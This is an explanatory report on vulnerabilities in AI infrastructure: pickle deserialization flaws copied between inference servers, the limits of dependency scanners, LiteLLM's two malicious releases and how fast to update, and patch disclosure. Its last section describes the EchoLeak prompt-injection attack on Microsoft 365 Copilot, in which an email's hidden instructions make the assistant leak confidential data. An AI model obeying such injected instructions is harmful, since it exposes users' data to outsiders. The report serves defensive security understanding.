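Meta and Modular removed the cause by replacing pickle with JSON or msgpack, whose messages cannot name a function to run. NVIDIA kept pickle but used HMAC to control who could use it. With HMAC, the sender computes a short code from the message and a secret key, and the receiver discards any message whose code does not match. This requires little rewriting, but anyone who obtains the key can still run commands, and the check protects only the connections that use it. Corgea, a security company, lists two later unpacking flaws in TensorRT-LLM and a change in which NVIDIA replaced pickle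 calls in code that handles model weights.

Lumelsky counts vLLM among the projects that fixed the flaw. But according to MITRE's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2025), the maintainers decided not to fix the old V0 engine because the fix was "fairly invasive" and V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0. They told anyone still using V0 across several machines to keep those machines on a secure network. The project's advisory of the same title (russellb, 2025) gives the same explanation but lists 0.10.0 as a patched version.

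The danger of the pattern depends on the program that uses it. In vLLM, the secondary machines connect to a primary machine and unpickle what it sends, so an attacker must first take over the primary or redirect the traffic between the machines. The flaw has a severity score of 8.0 out of 10 in its CVE record. An attacker needs local access to the server to exploit the TensorRT-LLM flaw, according to GCVE (2025), a European vulnerability database. Attackers could exploit later flaws in SGLang by sending a single message to an open port.

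### SGLang's unfinished repair

On 5 November 2025, eight days before Lumelsky's article, SGLang added a broker (a program that passes messages along) with the same weakness to its image and video generation code. The broker listened on every network connection the machine had and unpickled whatever arrived. Lumelsky reported that month that SGLang's maintainers had acknowledged Oligo's analysis, so the project was discussing the flaw at about the time it added this new instance.

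Igor Stepansky of Orca Security found the broker's flaw on 4 February 2026 and reported it the same day to SGLang and to the coordination centre CERT/CC. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-3059, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. CVE-2026-3060 is the same mistake in a component that moves data between machines, and CVE-2026-3989 affects a script that replays crash records. Attackers can exploit the first two only if the operator has turned on the affected features, which a text-only server does not need.

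The maintainers did not answer either party. CERT/CC wrote a proposed patch that made the broker accept connections only from its own machine and switched its messages to msgpack. But the patched program fell back to pickle if a message was not valid msgpack, so an attacker could still send a pickle, and only the connection limit kept outsiders away. Orca published its findings on 11 March with no fix available.

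Eight days later, the contributor zwang86 (2026) proposed a fix in *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989* that would keep pickle but restrict it with lists of permitted and forbidden functions. One maintainer asked whether this would slow the server down, and measurements showed a negligible delay of 300 to 500 nanoseconds per message. The same maintainer approved the change but thought the CVEs overstated the danger, since inference servers usually run on guarded private networks. Anyscale had made a similar argument about Ray.

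Another maintainer, kpham-sgl, objected that attackers could get around the filter no matter how carefully its lists were written, and posted a bypass that the AI model Claude had suggested. The two then discussed options for a full repair. Msgpack would remove the cause, but it does not support the tensors (arrays of numbers that models compute with) in some of the messages. A signature like NVIDIA's would keep the message format unchanged, but every sender and receiver would need the key. They put off the decision, and the change that went into SGLang on 27 March applied the filter only to the crash script, leaving the other two flaws for later.

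The public records disagree on whether version 0.5.10 fixes all three flaws. CERT/CC revised its notice on 7 April to say that it does, but the code change it cites deals only with the script. Another fix may have entered the release separately. GCVE (2026) lists 0.5.10 as affected by CVE-2026-3059, while INCIBE's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists only 0.5.5 to 0.5.9. Someone running 0.5.10 could get a warning or a clean result depending on which database their scanner uses.

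CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), dated 16 July, describes the same pattern in another optional part of SGLang, which accepted and unpickled messages from anyone who could reach it. Two weeks later, CERT/CC announced six more vulnerabilities. One let attackers bypass the SafeUnpickler filter through gaps in its list of forbidden functions, much as kpham-sgl had predicted in March. Another let outsiders copy the model's weights if the operator had set no access keys.

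CERT/CC had tried and failed to coordinate with the maintainers, and none of the six had a patch when it announced them. The maintainers had started to move SGLang to msgpack, but the setting that makes its processes exchange pickles was still on by default. CERT/CC advises operators to turn that setting off and to keep the server away from untrusted networks. SGLang (2026) lists seven further numbered releases up to 0.5.23 on 30 October, but CERT/CC's July notice does not list a fixed version.

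SGLang appears to be actively maintained, with a new release about every two weeks, but it seems to have lacked a person whose job was to answer security reports. After the March change was merged, CERT/CC's coordinator commented on it to ask how to get someone from the project to join future cases. The amount of work also matters. Orca counted more than 20 places where SGLang unpickled data, and different developers maintain the two components Orca reported in February. Fixing only the place named in each report leaves the others in the code, where another researcher could find them.

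### Why dependency scanners miss copied code

Most companies learn about flaws in open-source software from a dependency scanner, which reads a list of the packages in a system, with their versions, and looks up each one in a database of known vulnerabilities. When a supplier provides such a list with its product, it is called a software bill of materials. Both the scanner and the list identify software by package name. GitLab's database lists *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) under the package vllm and *CVE-2026-3059* (2026) under sglang.

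According to its package page, SGLang reused code from vLLM and five other projects. Two of those, FlashInfer and Outlines, are also listed as dependencies, so a scanner would check them. vLLM is not listed, because the copied code is part of SGLang itself and installing SGLang does not install vLLM. If somebody discovered a new flaw in that code and reported it to vLLM, a company running only SGLang would get no alert until somebody filed a separate entry for SGLang.

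Listing more packages would not help, since the copied file is not a package. The list would have to record that the file came from vLLM and which version it came from. The comment "Adapted from vLLM" is an informal record of this kind, but it is meant for human readers, and a developer can delete it or never write it.

Other tools compare the code itself, for instance by searching for fragments that closely match a known vulnerable function. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that such detectors work well when a flaw travels with copied code. They would have had a good chance of finding the file in SGLang while it still resembled the original, but they have less to match as a project rewrites the code it copied.

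Copies can also lose a fix. In April 2026 an SGLang developer found that merging two versions of the code had silently dropped 137 lines from one branch, including the function that repaired the crash script. The main version still had that function. A scanner that relies on version numbers would not have detected the difference.

Scanners also overlook configuration, as with Ray's login. A scanner that flags every copy of SGLang 0.5.9 for CVE-2026-3059 will also flag text-only servers on which the broker never starts. The same scanner can therefore flag a harmless installation while missing a vulnerable file in a neighboring program.

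### Who tells the projects that copied the code

No one is responsible for finding and warning everyone who has copied a piece of flawed code. The maintainers of the original usually don't know who has copied it, because open-source licences let people copy without asking. A centre such as CERT/CC can bring many suppliers together to deal with one flaw, but only after someone has worked out which suppliers have it. European Union law will require makers to report a flaw in a component to whoever maintains that component, but not to others who copied the same code.

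Oligo looked for the copied flaw in other projects and warned them about it, though it could have stopped after the first. Its warnings didn't guarantee a repair, as with Sarathi-Serve, a server Microsoft built for research. Research code can keep circulating long after its developers have moved on.

The project that copies a file is in the best position to keep track of it, since it knows where the file came from and can subscribe to the original project's security notices. But a notice is of limited use without a fix. When vLLM left its old engine unfixed, its own users could switch to the new one. Projects built on the old engine's code had no patch to copy, so they had to write their own or follow the advice about secure networks.

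### The same mistake in code that nobody copied

Dong and colleagues studied a broader problem, in which developers independently make the same mistake because their programs do similar jobs. They call each such flaw a variant, in which the same kind of outside input reaches the same kind of dangerous operation in the same way, even if the code looks different.

One example involves LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift, two programs for further training a model. Both have a web page where the user can enter the location of an adapter, a small file of weights that modifies a model. LLaMA-Factory opened the file with a loading function that can unpickle its contents, so a malicious adapter could run commands. In ms-swift, the web page assembles a command that starts a second program, which loads the file. The danger is the same, but a tool that follows calls from function to function can't trace the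 path into the second program.

To see how common such overlap is, Dong and colleagues collected 688 AI infrastructure projects from the code-hosting site GitHub. Separately, they gathered 251 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, 232 of which came with enough detail to show how an attacker triggers them. They then grouped these by the job of the affected code and the type of flaw. The strongest patterns across projects were:

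| Pattern | Vulnerabilities | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that exhaust a model server's resources | 16 | 4 |
| Ways around access controls | 13 | 4 |
| Tricking a server into fetching an address the attacker chose | 11 | 7 |
| Unsafe unpacking when loading a model | 9 | 5 |

These four patterns account for 49 of the 232 vulnerabilities. The 251 vulnerabilities come from only 18 projects, so the study does not show how often flaws recur across all 688. The first three patterns are also common in ordinary web software, and without a comparison group it is hard to tell whether AI projects repeat one another's mistakes more than other projects do. Unsafe model loading is more specific to AI and is the most similar to ShadowMQ.

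Dong and colleagues then built InfraScope, a tool that looks for variants of a known vulnerability elsewhere. A language model first describes how the known flaw works and what each part of the target program does. A second agent searches the parts that do a similar job, starting with the closest match. A third checks each suspected flaw against the code and, where possible, tries to exploit it in an isolated environment.

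They tested InfraScope on 20 projects with eight known flaws as starting points, alongside Claude Code, a general coding agent, and Vulnhalla, which uses a language model to filter the output of a conventional code scanner:

| Tool | Candidates reported | Real | False | Missed | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfraScope | 31 | 24 | 7 | 45 | 52 million |
| Claude Code | 64 | 25 | 39 | 44 | 384 million |
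| Vulnhalla | 26 | 10 | 16 | 59 | 15 million |

Seven of InfraScope's 31 reports were wrong, compared with 39 of Claude Code's 64. InfraScope's greater accuracy would save maintainers time, which matters when checking reports is the bottleneck, as participants at the CVE Program's July forum said it was.

InfraScope is much less useful as proof that a project is clean. It missed 45 of the 69 real variants in the benchmark, which includes only variants that at least one of the three tools found, so the true share it missed could be higher. Many of the misses came from a limit of three rounds of inspection per project. In GPT-SoVITS, a speech generator, InfraScope reported the missing flaws after eight rounds, at about three times the cost. The tests used DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from 2025, and a current model might more often search the whole project before stopping.

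In several of the false reports, as with Ray, whether the behavior is a flaw depends on who is supposed to have access. For example, InfraScope flagged a notebook in the robot simulator IsaacSim because it runs whatever code the user enters, but notebooks are designed to do that.

InfraScope found more than 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities. This total includes results from a separate test on the agent software OpenClaw. When the study appeared in May 2026, maintainers had acknowledged 11 of the vulnerabilities, and four had received CVE numbers.

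### What a published fix gives away

Meta repaired Llama Stack in October 2024, and the flaws in vLLM and TensorRT-LLM became public in May 2025. In those seven months, anyone who read Meta's fix could have searched other projects for recv_pyobj, as Oligo did. There is no sign in the records that attackers took the opportunity. CISA noted no exploitation of the vLLM flaw when the flaw was published, and Orca had seen no exploitation of its three SGLang flaws by March 2026. But both observations date from around the time of disclosure, and attacks often start later.

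Searches like this have become cheap. Dong and colleagues put the cost of having a model describe all 20 projects at about 63 cents. The full InfraScope run used roughly 14 times as many tokens, so it probably cost around ten dollars. An attacker could run the same kind of search on the day a fix appears. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this risk and withhold attack details and identifying information for unfixed flaws.

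Keeping a flaw secret until every related project has a patch would let the slowest project set the publication date, and SGLang did not reply. Others can also find the flaw during the wait. The research team Antiproof independently found the one in SGLang's broker and reported it on 10 March 2026, five weeks after Stepansky had and one day before Orca published.

Publication also helps defenders. The contributor who proposed SGLang's filter cited the ShadowMQ research, and kpham-sgl pointed to NVIDIA's published code as a model for the signature check. It would be more practical to search other projects for variants of the flaw during the embargo and warn the affected ones privately, with a fixed publication date. The search takes little work compared with the repair, and projects that respond to the warning would have a patch ready by the time attackers start studying the first project's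 patch.

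## LiteLLM: malicious updates and how fast to install a new version

LiteLLM is open-source software that lets a company's programs use many providers' language models through one connection. In March and October 2026, attackers published malicious versions that stole passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. In spring 2026, other attackers exploited flaws in two other AI programs within a day of the flaws being announced. Waiting to install a new version of LiteLLM can therefore reduce the risk of installing malicious code, but it also leaves known flaws open to attack for longer.

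### What LiteLLM does

LiteLLM is a gateway, software that passes requests from a company's programs to AI model providers. A company might use one provider's model for customer questions, another's for programming and a third when either of those is down. Each provider requires its own request format and issues its own API key, a secret string that identifies which customer is calling and whom to bill. With LiteLLM, the programs send all their requests to one place in one format. LiteLLM translates each request, attaches the right key, forwards it and records the cost.

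The gateway holds the keys for every provider the company uses, and all the prompts and answers pass through it. It is also very widely used, with 97 million downloads a month according to *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026).

Woollacott's article, published on 15 October, described two flaws that the security company Check Point had found. One let any user with an account, even a read-only one, take over the gateway. LiteLLM had fixed this flaw in version 1.83.0, released on 30 March, so anyone who had updated since then was already safe from it. The other flaw let an attacker redirect the gateway's requests to another server and collect the keys. The article advised users to patch immediately, but six days later the newest version of LiteLLM was malicious.

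### The March compromise

Most users get LiteLLM from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site that distributes Python software. In March a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner, exposed the token that LiteLLM used to publish there. On 24 March attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before the site quarantined these versions, blocking further downloads.

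LiteLLM's founders wrote in *Security Townhall Updates* that the packages were live for about 40 minutes, much less than PyPI's figure (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). PyPI's figure fits the other evidence better. At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, 40 minutes would produce only 68,000 downloads, even if every user fetched the newest version. In addition, PyPI received the first user report 79 minutes after the upload.

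PyPI estimated from the same rates that 40 to 50% of installs were unpinned, meaning they took the newest version. Many of these were probably automated systems that reinstall their software each time they run.

LiteLLM then rebuilt its release pipeline, the automated steps that turn source code into published packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the new pipeline had isolated environments and stronger security checks. The project also switched to Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that replaces the long-lived publishing token with one that expires almost at once, so a thief could no longer steal a token and use it weeks later.

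### How attackers released version 1.107.0

The second compromise began on 27 May, when someone mistakenly added a configuration file to one of LiteLLM's public code repositories. The file contained the master key to an internal tool. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) explains that the team noticed quickly, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation. But nobody revoked the master key, so anyone who had already copied the file could still use the key.

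The internal tool ran AI agents that needed a GitHub token to propose changes to LiteLLM's code. The tool's token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all the owner's permissions, although one that could only propose changes would have been enough. The owner's token also bypassed the extra login that GitHub normally requires before sensitive changes.

On 10 October, 136 days after the mistake, an attacker used the master key to enter the tool and took the owner's token. That evening the attacker ran short programs inside LiteLLM's repositories that sent out two engineers' tokens, and deleted the records of those runs minutes later. The attacker also searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to AI models.

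Eleven days later, the attacker tried to change the release pipeline to take its source code from a lookalike repository, "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI". The repository that controlled releases had strict approval rules, and the change did not get through. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch the rules off, one engineer's token to start the release, and the other's to approve it.

The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at about 11:39 UTC on 21 October. Ready-made images of LiteLLM for Docker, a system for running packaged software, followed at 11:46. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06. It was early morning in California, and the maintainers learned of the release only shortly before 13:00. PyPI quarantined the package at 13:23. The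 Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because the maintainers first had to wake the people with access to them.

Normally an engineer starts a release, and then a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it. The maintainers had relaxed this rule earlier the same week so that they could publish releases and bug fixes more often. One engineer could now start a release and any other could approve it, so two stolen tokens were enough to publish one.

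It is uncertain how much this change mattered. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker relax the rule anyway, and they think the attacker used the engineers' tokens to look less suspicious. But the attacker had already taken the conspicuous step of switching off the protections on the release repository, and no one stopped the release in the next half-hour. The unrevoked key and the token's excessive permissions contributed more to the damage. Still, the change removed the only approval that required someone to be in the office, during a week with more releases than usual to check.

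### What the malicious version did

Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that the package added three files to the folder where Python keeps its installed software. These files ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one unrelated to LiteLLM. They collected cloud passwords, browser passwords, the keys developers use to log in to servers, and the provider keys in LiteLLM's database. A background program repeated the theft every hour and could download further code.

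LiteLLM told anyone who had installed version 1.107.0 on an internet-connected computer to replace every password and key the computer could access. Rolling back to an earlier version would not have fixed the problem, because the attacker already had the keys.

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the cloud security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be used through stolen Amazon cloud accounts. Criminals do this to run models at someone else's expense. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Australian police charged two men in connection with the group that investigators linked to the March attack, but the October attacker remained unidentified.

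### Why a valid signature did not help

A publisher signs a file with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the file is the one the publisher signed. This protects users if someone alters the file on its way to them or publishes a fake under the same name.

LiteLLM acknowledged that in October its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The attacker had chosen what the pipeline built, so checking the signature would only have confirmed that the file came from LiteLLM's official pipeline.

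The reforms after March had the same limit. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), from Mozilla.ai, which makes a competing gateway, argues that if a project publishes only through its pipeline, an attacker cannot use a hijacked developer account to release a malicious package. That is true only if the account has no control over the pipeline. LiteLLM's attacker had the owner's token, and so could redirect the pipeline itself to release a malicious package.

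Comparing the PyPI release with the public source code would have revealed the problem, but reading only the code on GitHub would not have. Singh found that the GitHub label for version 1.107.0 pointed to code marked as version 1.108.0. The source archive on PyPI also had a line, absent from the public code, that made the build tool include a folder called "cook".

This comparison is hard to automate. The malicious archive differed from the public code in five files, but in four of them the difference was a harmless line that LiteLLM's genuine releases also contain. A tool that flagged every difference would flag the genuine releases too, and users would soon ignore it.

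Since November, LiteLLM has signed releases without a stored key, so attackers have no signing key to steal. But a hijacked pipeline could still produce valid signatures. An approval step outside GitHub would protect better against a repeat of October's incident, because no GitHub token could switch it off.

### How quickly attackers use a published flaw

Two attacks that the security company Sysdig recorded in spring 2026 illustrate the case for installing updates quickly. Both began before anyone had published ready-made attack code.

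LMDeploy is an inference server for models that can also read images. A request can include the web address of an image, which the server then fetches. The server did not check where the address led, so an outsider could make it contact machines on the owner's private network. GitHub listed the flaw in its main advisory database on 21 April. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that the first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes later, on a decoy server that Sysdig had set up. In eight minutes, the attacker asked for the server's cloud credentials and tested which databases and other services were running behind it.

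Langflow is a tool for building AI agents by dragging boxes on a screen. One of its web addresses accepted designs without a login and ran any Python code they contained. According to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), attackers reached the company's decoy machines about 20 hours after the advisory of 17 March. The first attackers only tested whether the attack worked. Within another five hours, one was copying the passwords and API keys stored on the machine.

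In both cases the advisory named the vulnerable part of the program and explained what was missing. Sysdig argues that a language model can write an attack from a description this detailed. Sysdig offers no direct evidence that these attackers used one, and a skilled person could have done the same work in that time.

Decoys show when attacks begin, but not how likely a particular server is to be hit. Sysdig set up its decoys after the advisories, so it would have missed any earlier attacks. Sysdig also sells software that detects attacks in progress, the protection it recommends when patching is too slow. However, its timings are precise and come with the attackers' actual requests. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, also reports a similar case at LiteLLM itself, an attack on the gateway's login check 36 hours after the flaw became public.

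The 2026 cases line up like this:

| Event | Time | What a 24-hour wait would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious LiteLLM on PyPI, October | 1 h 44 min until quarantine | Avoided it |
| Malicious LiteLLM on PyPI, March | 2 h 32 min until quarantine | Avoided it |
| Malicious telnyx (another Python package), March | 3 h 42 min until quarantine | Avoided it |
| LMDeploy flaw | 12 h 31 min until first known attack | Left the server open for about 11½ hours |
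| Langflow flaw | About 20 h until first known attack | Left the server open for about 4 hours |
| LiteLLM login flaw | 36 h until first known attack | Ended before the attack |

The last three rows assume the fixed version came out with the advisory. If the fix comes out earlier, part of the wait is over before attackers read about the flaw. LMDeploy's developers posted an advisory in their own repository three days before GitHub listed it, so users who followed that repository had three and a half days before the first known attack.

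This head start may be disappearing. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry*, write that anyone can now give an AI model the changes in a new release and ask which flaws they fix. They assume that attacks now follow releases, where they used to follow advisories. They have not measured this, and the attacker on LMDeploy in April still seems to have waited for the listing. But if they are right, each day that users wait to update gives attackers more time to study the fix.

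### What a waiting period gains

PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any version published in the last few days. PyPI's example uses three days. Security researchers and early users usually find malicious releases within that time, as they did in all three cases in the table.

The benefit of waiting depends on how often a system installs new software. The malicious version was available for 152 minutes in March and 104 minutes in October. An automated build that fetched the newest LiteLLM once a day, at a random time, would have had about an 11% chance of picking it up in March and a 7% chance in October, or 17% for at least one of the two. A build that ran every hour would have picked it up both times. Someone who upgraded by hand once a month would have had a chance of roughly 1 in 175. Waiting one day before installing each new version would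 have reduced all of these chances to zero.

How much harm a wait does depends on how fast the organisation would otherwise have installed the fix. Sysdig puts the median time to deploy a patch at about 20 days. At that pace, one more day makes little difference, and the organisation would gain more by speeding up the rest of its process. The wait matters more for a team that can patch within three hours, because it would be most of the team's total delay. A three-day wait would use up all of the shortest deadline that CISA sets for American federal agencies.

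How long to wait before installing a new version also depends on where the software runs. A developer's laptop or a build machine holds many valuable keys but does not usually accept requests from strangers, so it benefits from waiting and risks little. A gateway or inference server open to the internet has more to lose than to gain from waiting, at least when the flaw is one that outsiders can exploit without an account.

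More LiteLLM users now seem to wait before installing new versions or pin the version they use. At 97 million downloads a month, about 230,000 downloads would normally fall within the 104 minutes in October. Wiz's count was 49,000, about a fifth of that, down from nearly half in March. The March and October counts come from different organisations and may not be strictly comparable, but both releases came out at a similar time of day.

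A cooldown in a Python installer does not cover Docker images. The October attack also compromised the images named "latest" and "main-stable", which stayed up for more than two and a half hours. Each of these names, even "main-stable", points to whatever the project last published under it. To pin an image, a user has to specify its checksum, a code computed from its exact contents.

### Exceptions for security fixes

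The obvious compromise is to delay ordinary updates and install security fixes immediately. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates automatically, work this way by default. A system may depend on thousands of packages, too many for anyone to decide by hand when to update each one.

The exception for urgent updates also creates a risk, because users skip the period in which others would have noticed something wrong. An attacker who controls a project could announce a malicious release as a critical fix. The October attacker did not need to, because LiteLLM users had just read that they should patch immediately. Anyone who did so at noon UTC on 21 October and asked for the newest version received the malicious one.

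Installing the oldest version that contains the fix is safer. Version 1.83.0 would have fixed the first of Check Point's flaws, and by October it had been public for more than six months. This approach also works for new flaws if the maintainers backport the fix to older versions. When LiteLLM disclosed another critical flaw on 27 October, it published patched releases of four earlier versions. Users could choose the one closest to the version they were running and avoid months of unrelated changes. But those releases were new that day, so users still had to trust the pipeline that built them.

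### Pinning and staged installation

Pinning would have kept out both malicious releases. PyPI recommends a lock file that includes every package's checksum. The installer then also rejects a file that someone has swapped under the same version number, which it could not detect from a list of names and versions alone.

But old versions have faults too. FutureSearch, a company that runs AI research agents, helped expose the March attack and afterwards made a habit of staying a release or two behind. Its account of what followed, *LiteLLM made us accidentally make our product free for a week* (2026), describes an upgrade to version 1.83.14 on 4 June. The company upgraded to get a fix for an unrelated bug, and its tests passed.

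That line of versions added a security feature that deleted the labels callers attach to their requests, unless an administrator had allowed them. Without it, a malicious caller could use false labels to charge another team. FutureSearch used these labels to bill its customers, so it stopped charging them, even though requests still worked and the model providers still charged FutureSearch. On the last day before anyone noticed, it served 74,636 model requests at a cost of $1,507.95, none of which carried the labels.

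The billing outage lasted six and a half days. FutureSearch had alarms for costs that rose too fast, but none for revenue that fell to zero. LiteLLM had listed the change in its release notes and logged a warning each time it deleted a label. It had also removed the feature from its main code three weeks before FutureSearch's upgrade, but had not backported the removal to the 1.83 line. FutureSearch had stayed behind the latest version for safety, and the version it chose still had the problem.

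Staged installation is better suited to faults like this. The operator installs the new version on a few machines, compares them with the rest, and continues only if nothing looks wrong. In July, two LiteLLM versions broke the reuse of stored prompts for some customers of Amazon's model service. Every answer was still correct, but their daily costs doubled or tripled. Comparing costs between machines running the old and new versions would probably have shown the increase within a day.

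A trial on a few machines can still miss some faults. In September, a customer's gateways ran out of memory and crashed dozens of times, and users received thousands of errors. The cause was a one-line change that masked passwords in LiteLLM's records of failed requests. The change made those records roughly double in size with every retry, but this did harm only when a model provider was failing and a database was unreachable at the same time, so a trial in a quiet week would have missed it. LiteLLM had merged a fix two days before it declared the faulty version stable, but left the fix out of that version.

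Staging an update offers little protection against a credential stealer, because the malicious version steals the keys from the first machine that runs it. Staging would help only if that machine had no real keys and could not reach other machines that did.

### Narrower permissions

The remedies so far all require the operator to guess whether the next version is more likely to be malicious or urgently needed. Limiting what a program can access helps in both cases, including while the operator is still deciding whether to install the update.

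Sysdig recommends that inference servers have outbound access only to the storage that holds their models and to their logging service. This rule would have stopped the flawed LMDeploy server from contacting the attacker's test address. A gateway also needs access to its model providers, but to nothing else. The October malware sent stolen data to www.litellm.dev, a domain that imitates the project's name. A list of permitted destinations would have blocked that transfer.

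Sysdig's preferred defense against flaws like LMDeploy's is a setting in Amazon's cloud, where machines can request temporary credentials from an internal address. The stricter mode requires them to first obtain a session token, using a type of request that an attacker could not send through the LMDeploy flaw. The operator can turn this mode on without changing LMDeploy.

These limits have to be in place before the attack, and they reduce the damage without removing the flaw. A gateway needs the provider keys to work, so whoever controls the gateway can still use the keys through it. Separate keys with low spending limits would make that less costly.

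The same remedy applies to the people who publish the software. If LiteLLM's internal tool had held a token that could only propose changes, rather than a master key, the leak would have let the attacker submit suspicious proposals but not control the release pipeline.

### More fixes than a small team can release

LiteLLM's maintainers relaxed their approval rule because they had too much to release. By 6 October they had finished a fix for a critical flaw that let an outsider become an administrator of the gateway without logging in. Because the flaw affected only paying enterprise customers, the maintainers for the first time gave those customers the fix through a private registry, a download site that requires a password. They kept the fix out of the public code until 27 October.

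Jensen and colleagues explain that the team had to build, test and publish every release twice, once for the public and once for the private site, while also producing many more backports. For three weeks, the release engineers did little else. Jensen and colleagues call this workable in an emergency but not sustainable. The approval rule changed in the third week, though they do not say that the private releases caused the change.

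Building the registry was easier than getting customers to use it. The team struggled to make sure every affected customer knew about the fix and had installed it, so it extended the secrecy by a week.

Jensen and colleagues consider the trial a success because customers could upgrade before attackers had the information they needed. But a secret fix is only useful while the project keeping it is secure, and an intruder had owner-level access to all of LiteLLM's repositories from 10 October until the maintainers locked down their accounts on 21 October. If the code of the fix was in one of those repositories, the intruder could have read it. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that this happened, and the intruder seems to have been looking for keys.

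LiteLLM has since opened a permanent private registry. Trail of Bits, a security company, examined LiteLLM's code as part of Patch the Planet, a programme it runs with OpenAI. It looked for new flaws, sorted through reports from other researchers and proposed fixes. LiteLLM plans to release the fixes over three to four weeks, putting those for the most severe flaws in the private registry first.

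In the October trial, everyone who needed the fix could see it. But many of the coming fixes may also concern the free version, whose users would then remain exposed during the secret period without knowing it. Meanwhile, every organisation with access to the registry could work out the flaw by comparing the old and new code. When LiteLLM announced the registry in October, it was still considering how to include users of the free version.

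## Microsoft 365 Copilot: repairing a weakness inside a model

Microsoft hosts Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, so customers don't have to decide when to install a fix, as LiteLLM's users did. In June 2025 Microsoft announced that it had fixed a flaw that let outsiders steal a customer's data by sending an email. The fix blocked that attack, but a language model may still follow instructions in text it was only supposed to read, and researchers have since found other ways to steal data.

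### EchoLeak and its repair

Copilot is part of Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams. It answers questions and drafts documents from the user's emails, files and chats, much as the insurer's chatbot answers from policy documents. But a stranger can add to Copilot's material by sending the user an email.

Aim Security, an AI security start-up, found that an email could contain instructions that made Copilot find confidential material and expose it to the sender, without the user clicking on anything. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak, and its CVE identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

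The flaw was partly in software and partly in the model. SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* describes it as a combination of conventional security flaws and prompt injection. A programmer can correct the code that decides what reaches the model and what may leave the system, but the model's tendency to act on a stranger's email came from training.

*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot functions and told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April but found related problems in May. Aim waited for the complete repair and published on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, thought five months was very long for a flaw like this. He attributed part of the delay to the flaw's novelty, because it took time to find the right teams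 at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Microsoft said that the flaw had affected no customers and that they did not need to do anything.

The public record of the flaw is of little practical use to customers. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the record, which has a tag for services that only the supplier runs and no version number to check. Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 9 April and published the record on 11 June, after the repair was in place. Customers could learn from it that company data had been open to theft for months, but they had nothing to install.

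The severity scores also differ. Microsoft gave the flaw 9.3 out of 10, assuming an attacker could affect systems beyond Copilot and alter some data. The US standards institute NIST assumed neither and gave it 7.5. CISA judged that attackers could automate the attack and gain total control, but recorded no exploitation. US federal agencies now have three days to fix a flaw with those two ratings on a system open to the internet. That deadline would not have helped here, because only Microsoft could make the repair.

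### Why the weakness remained

Database software can keep commands separate from data, so it doesn't run a customer's surname that happens to look like a command. A language model has no equivalent barrier, because its instructions and the retrieved emails reach it as a single text. Training can teach it to give the operator's instructions more weight than a sentence in an email, but it doesn't always do so, and an attacker can keep trying new wordings.

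Gruss called this the basic design flaw of AI agents, which handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". He expected a lasting fix to require redesigning either the models, so that they better distinguish instructions from data, or the applications around them.

In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection might never be fully preventable and advised developers to limit the damage a manipulated model can do. The same month, OpenAI wrote about its browser agent that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams. Both positions are compatible with Gruss's redesign, but the two organisations treat the risk as something to manage in the meantime.

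Experts foresaw this before assistants like Copilot were common. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) summarised a 2022 workshop of security specialists, lawyers and officials, and predicted that because models are so hard to repair, organisations would be more likely to keep systems with known weaknesses online and try to reduce the risk.

Copilot's record in 2026 fits that prediction. In June, Microsoft patched SearchLeak, a flaw that exposed emails and authentication codes, according to OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026). The security company Varonis had found it. In August, Microsoft patched another flaw that Varonis had found, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

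On 3 December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more zero-click flaws that the network security company Cato had found. Microsoft had repaired them on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knew of no real attacks that used them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

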